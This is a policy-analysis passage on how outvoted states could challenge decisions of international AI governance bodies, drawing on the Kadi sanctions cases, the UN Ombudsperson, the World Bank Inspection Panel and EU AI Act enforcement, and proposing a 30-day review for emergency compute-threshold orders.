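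### Letting a few members force an inquiry

*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) describes several rules that let a minority start a procedure without letting it decide the outcome. One fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a recorded vote, and the minority on a House committee can call its own witnesses. International organisations often let a set number of members call an emergency session.

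At the US Supreme Court, four of the nine justices can have a case heard. The other five still control the result and can dismiss the case even if the four object, as *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) explains. But they will ordinarily have read the briefs and heard the argument first.

The majority may reverse whatever the minority starts under such rules, so Vermeule proposes using them for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing information. If six members of an AI council could make a developer's safety tests public, the other nine could not reverse the disclosure. That is an advantage if the tests reveal a cover-up, but it would be a disaster if they revealed how to build a dangerous model. For some documents, the minority should therefore be able to force disclosure only to independent reviewers with security clearance.

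The number of members needed to start an inquiry strongly affects how many decisions lead to one. Suppose each of the 15 members would want an inquiry into a given decision with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. If one member could start an inquiry, 79 per cent of decisions would lead to one, compared with 6 per cent if four had to ask together. Requiring four would still let a fixed bloc of six start an inquiry whenever it wanted, but would prevent a state with no allies from ever starting one. The treaty could therefore require four members for an inquiry into a general rule, but let any state challenge an order aimed at its own territory.

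### How challenges have worked in practice

To challenge a binding decision, an outvoted state must have notice of it, know the reasons for it and see enough of the evidence to answer them. The rules must allow the state to complain, and someone outside the majority must hear the complaint. If the decision stays in force during the review, a successful challenge may come too late, but a state could delay a decision for months with a hopeless complaint if every complaint suspends it. The reviewer also needs the power to provide a remedy, which could range from a critical report to cancelling the decision.

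The UN's list of people linked to al-Qaida originally failed on most of these points. Governments had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list, and a committee of the Security Council's 15 members decided who was on it. Removing a name required consensus, so any member could block this. The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 without giving him a hearing or showing him the evidence against him.

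Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that put the sanctions into effect. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled it as far as it concerned him, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The Court let the freeze continue for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The Commission sent him a summary of the allegations and froze his assets again. He won a second case in 2010, and the Court upheld that ruling in July 2013, nine months after the UN removed him from its sanctions list.

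The second case also dealt with secret evidence. The Court accepted that security might justify withholding material from Kadi, but said that judges must be able to examine it. If the authorities refused to show it to the judges, the judges had to decide on the evidence they had. The listing required a solid factual basis for at least one of the reasons given, and the Court found none.

In December 2009, after the first judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. At first she could only report to the committee, which still needed consensus to remove a name, so any one member could block a removal. In 2011 the Council changed the rule so that a name she recommended removing came off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agreed to keep it or one of them took the matter to the full Council.

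The office completed roughly 90 cases in its first decade or so, and about two thirds ended in removal. The committee overruled none of the office's recommendations to remove a name in that time. This is good evidence that a reviewer without a judge's formal powers can change results when the reviewer's recommendations take effect by default. But the success rate is partly due to the poor quality of many early listings, and the cases concerned individuals, on whom governments may give way more readily than on a policy. The office was also fragile. It was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018 and depended on governments' willingness to share their intelligence.

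The World Bank's Inspection Panel has weaker powers. The Bank created it in 1993 to hear complaints from people harmed by Bank-financed projects. Two or more of them can ask the three-member Panel to examine whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Panel needs the Bank board's approval to investigate, and it cannot stop a project or award compensation. In its first 25 years it received about 130 complaints and investigated about 35. The rest included some outside its remit and some that the Bank's managers settled by promising changes.

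In June 1999 the World Bank's board approved a Chinese project that would have moved about 58,000 poor farmers into a traditionally Tibetan area, although the United States and Germany voted against it. The board agreed to withhold the $40 million for the resettlement until it had considered any review by the Bank's Inspection Panel, which later found serious breaches of the Bank's policies. In July 2000 China withdrew its request for that money and said it would pay for the project itself.

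The two governments that had lost the vote kept the Bank out of the project but did not stop the project itself. The suspension was essential, because a report on money already spent would have changed little. But the Panel had influence only over a borrower that wanted the Bank's money. An AI body could use a similar review when it distributed computing time or funds, but the review would achieve less against a country that could train the same model with its own chips.

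Kadi's success also depended on a court outside the organisation that made the decision. An outvoted state's courts could likewise refuse to enforce an AI body's orders until the body provided a fair hearing. This would give the minority leverage, but a government that controlled its judges could use the same method to escape any safety rule it disliked.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

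The European Union already has a supranational system with binding powers over general-purpose AI models. Developers' duties under its AI Act began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and seek access to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

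The member states don't vote on these enforcement decisions. Each has one representative on the AI Board. The Commission informs the Board of the measures it takes, and the Board can advise the Commission but cannot order or stop an investigation. A government that is always outvoted on the Board therefore loses only the chance to shape the Board's advice. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers, with no guarantee that it will.

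Governments have a little more control over the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, and the Commission can change that number. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Council can object only if at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, agree, so a government that opposed a new threshold would need at least 19 others to block it there.

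Any EU member state, including one that was outvoted, has two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision. It can sue alone and does not have to show that the decision harms it. A developer can also challenge a decision addressed to it. Both kinds of case would normally start in the General Court, and the ruling could be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Court of Justice accepted in 2021, in a case brought by Venezuela, that a country outside the EU can sue too, but that country must show that the measure directly concerns it.

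Judges can annul a decision if the Commission exceeded its powers, broke an essential procedural rule or violated the developer's rights. They can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On technical questions they usually intervene only if the Commission has made a clear error. A developer might therefore win by showing that the Commission ignored its test results, but probably not by arguing that a different threshold would be wiser. Judges applied the same limit when Slovakia and Hungary challenged the relocation of asylum seekers.

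Suing does not suspend the decision. The court can order a suspension, but the applicant must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and losing money rarely counts. A full case often takes well over a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Before the Commission fines a developer, the Act requires it first to send its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

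These procedures favor a developer that wants less regulation over a government that wants more. A member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, but most of the Commission's enforcement powers under the Act are discretionary (it "may" use them), and judges would seldom turn that discretion into an obligation.

No fine or court judgment under the new powers appears to be public as of December 2026. This is unsurprising after four months, since an investigation and a hearing have to come first. Nobody yet knows, therefore, how closely the judges will examine a technical decision about AI.

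| Part of a challenge | UN al-Qaida list since 2011 | World Bank Inspection Panel | EU enforcement on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Summary of reasons after listing | Project documents | Preliminary findings before a fine |
| Who may complain | The listed person or group | Two or more affected people | The developer or any member state |
| Who reviews | Ombudsperson | Three-member Panel | General Court, then Court of Justice |
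| Evidence | What governments agree to share | The Bank's files and staff | The Commission's file |
| Suspended meanwhile? | No | Only if the Bank agrees | Only if the court orders it |
| Remedy | Removal, unless all 15 members or the Security Council keep the name | A report, then a decision by the board | Annulment, or a different fine |

### Thirty days under the Superintelligence Agency

The draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency would allow much faster decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's Director-General could lower a compute threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

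Suppose the Director-General learns of a training method that can produce a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computation, and lowers the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. One member state hosts an approved medical project that needs 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The project uses about 300 chips, which together perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. It is halfway through its 40 days and has to stop immediately.

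The state has no chance to object beforehand. Article III of the draft, which sets out the emergency power, does not require the Director-General to give notice or written reasons, and provides no appeal. If every UN member joined, 178 of the 193 would have no council seat and would need a council member to speak for them. A state with a seat could argue its case during the 24-hour search for consensus. If nine members always voted together, they could then approve the lower limit over the other six.

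The six could still boycott the council. If they all stayed away until the 30 days ran out, the lower limit would lapse for lack of a quorum, even if the danger were real. The Director-General might respond by issuing the same change again, which Article III does not forbid, and could thereby make a temporary power permanent without a vote.

Once the council had approved the change, the state could complain to the conference of all members, but the conference might not meet for months. The state could also seek the Director-General's dismissal, which would require at least ten council votes.

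Secrecy would make any challenge harder. The best evidence for the lower limit would be the new training method, and publishing it would help people build the models the agency wants to prevent. The host state can't judge the danger without the details, but if it has its own AI industry, the other members have reason not to trust it with those details. Under the method used in Kadi's second case, independent reviewers could examine the full evidence while the state received a summary. This would solve only part of the problem, because if the Director-General refused to show the reviewers the evidence, they could not safely restore the old limit just because he had failed to prove his case.

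Challenges can also take too long. An Ombudsperson's inquiry takes around six months, and the EU's courts usually take longer. The medical project needs only 20 more days, so it would finish during even a three-week review if it were allowed to continue. The order therefore has to stay in force during the review. That would leave 300 chips idle for 30 days, at a cost of $432,000 (216,000 chip-hours at $2 each). The agency could afford to repay this if the order proved unjustified. For a body that allowed frontier training, a similar halt to 100,000 chips would cost $144 million, so compensation would be a much more serious commitment.

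A treaty could fit a basic review into the 30 days:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect, and every member receives a summary of the reasons |
| 2 | Three reviewers receive the full evidence |
| 5 | Deadline for a challenge by an affected state or any four council members |
| 14 | The reviewers question the Director-General and hear the challengers |
| 21 | The reviewers give the council their finding and publish a safe version |
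| 30 | The order lapses unless the council has approved it |

Members would have to choose the reviewers before any emergency, since there would be no time to argue about them once one began. If each appointment required ten votes on the council, neither the nine nor the six could fill the posts alone. But the six might block every candidate to keep the posts empty, so existing reviewers should stay until the council agreed on successors.

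The reviewers' finding could change the number of votes needed. If they found adequate evidence of danger, the council could approve the order by simple majority, as in the draft. If they did not, approval would take ten votes, so the nine would have to persuade at least one of the six. The council could still act on a danger that the reviewers had underestimated. Reissuing a lapsed order on the same evidence should also take ten votes.

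The reviewers could also suggest a narrower order. If the medical project did not use the new method, inspectors might be able to monitor it until it finished, while the lower limit applied to everyone else. The host state could propose this itself, but the nine would have more reason to trust the proposal if it came from reviewers with no stake in the project.

The same procedure could help states that think the limit is too high. Four council members could require the Director-General to explain within a week why he had not lowered it, and ask the reviewers to examine his answer. They couldn't impose a lower limit themselves, since that power would let four states halt training everywhere. But a written refusal would make it harder for him to claim later that nobody had warned him.

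None of this would help if the majority could ignore an unfavourable finding. The treaty would have to oblige inspectors to stop enforcing an order that lacked the required votes. If the chips enforced the limits themselves, the extension could require the reviewers' digital signature, which they would give only after checking the vote count.
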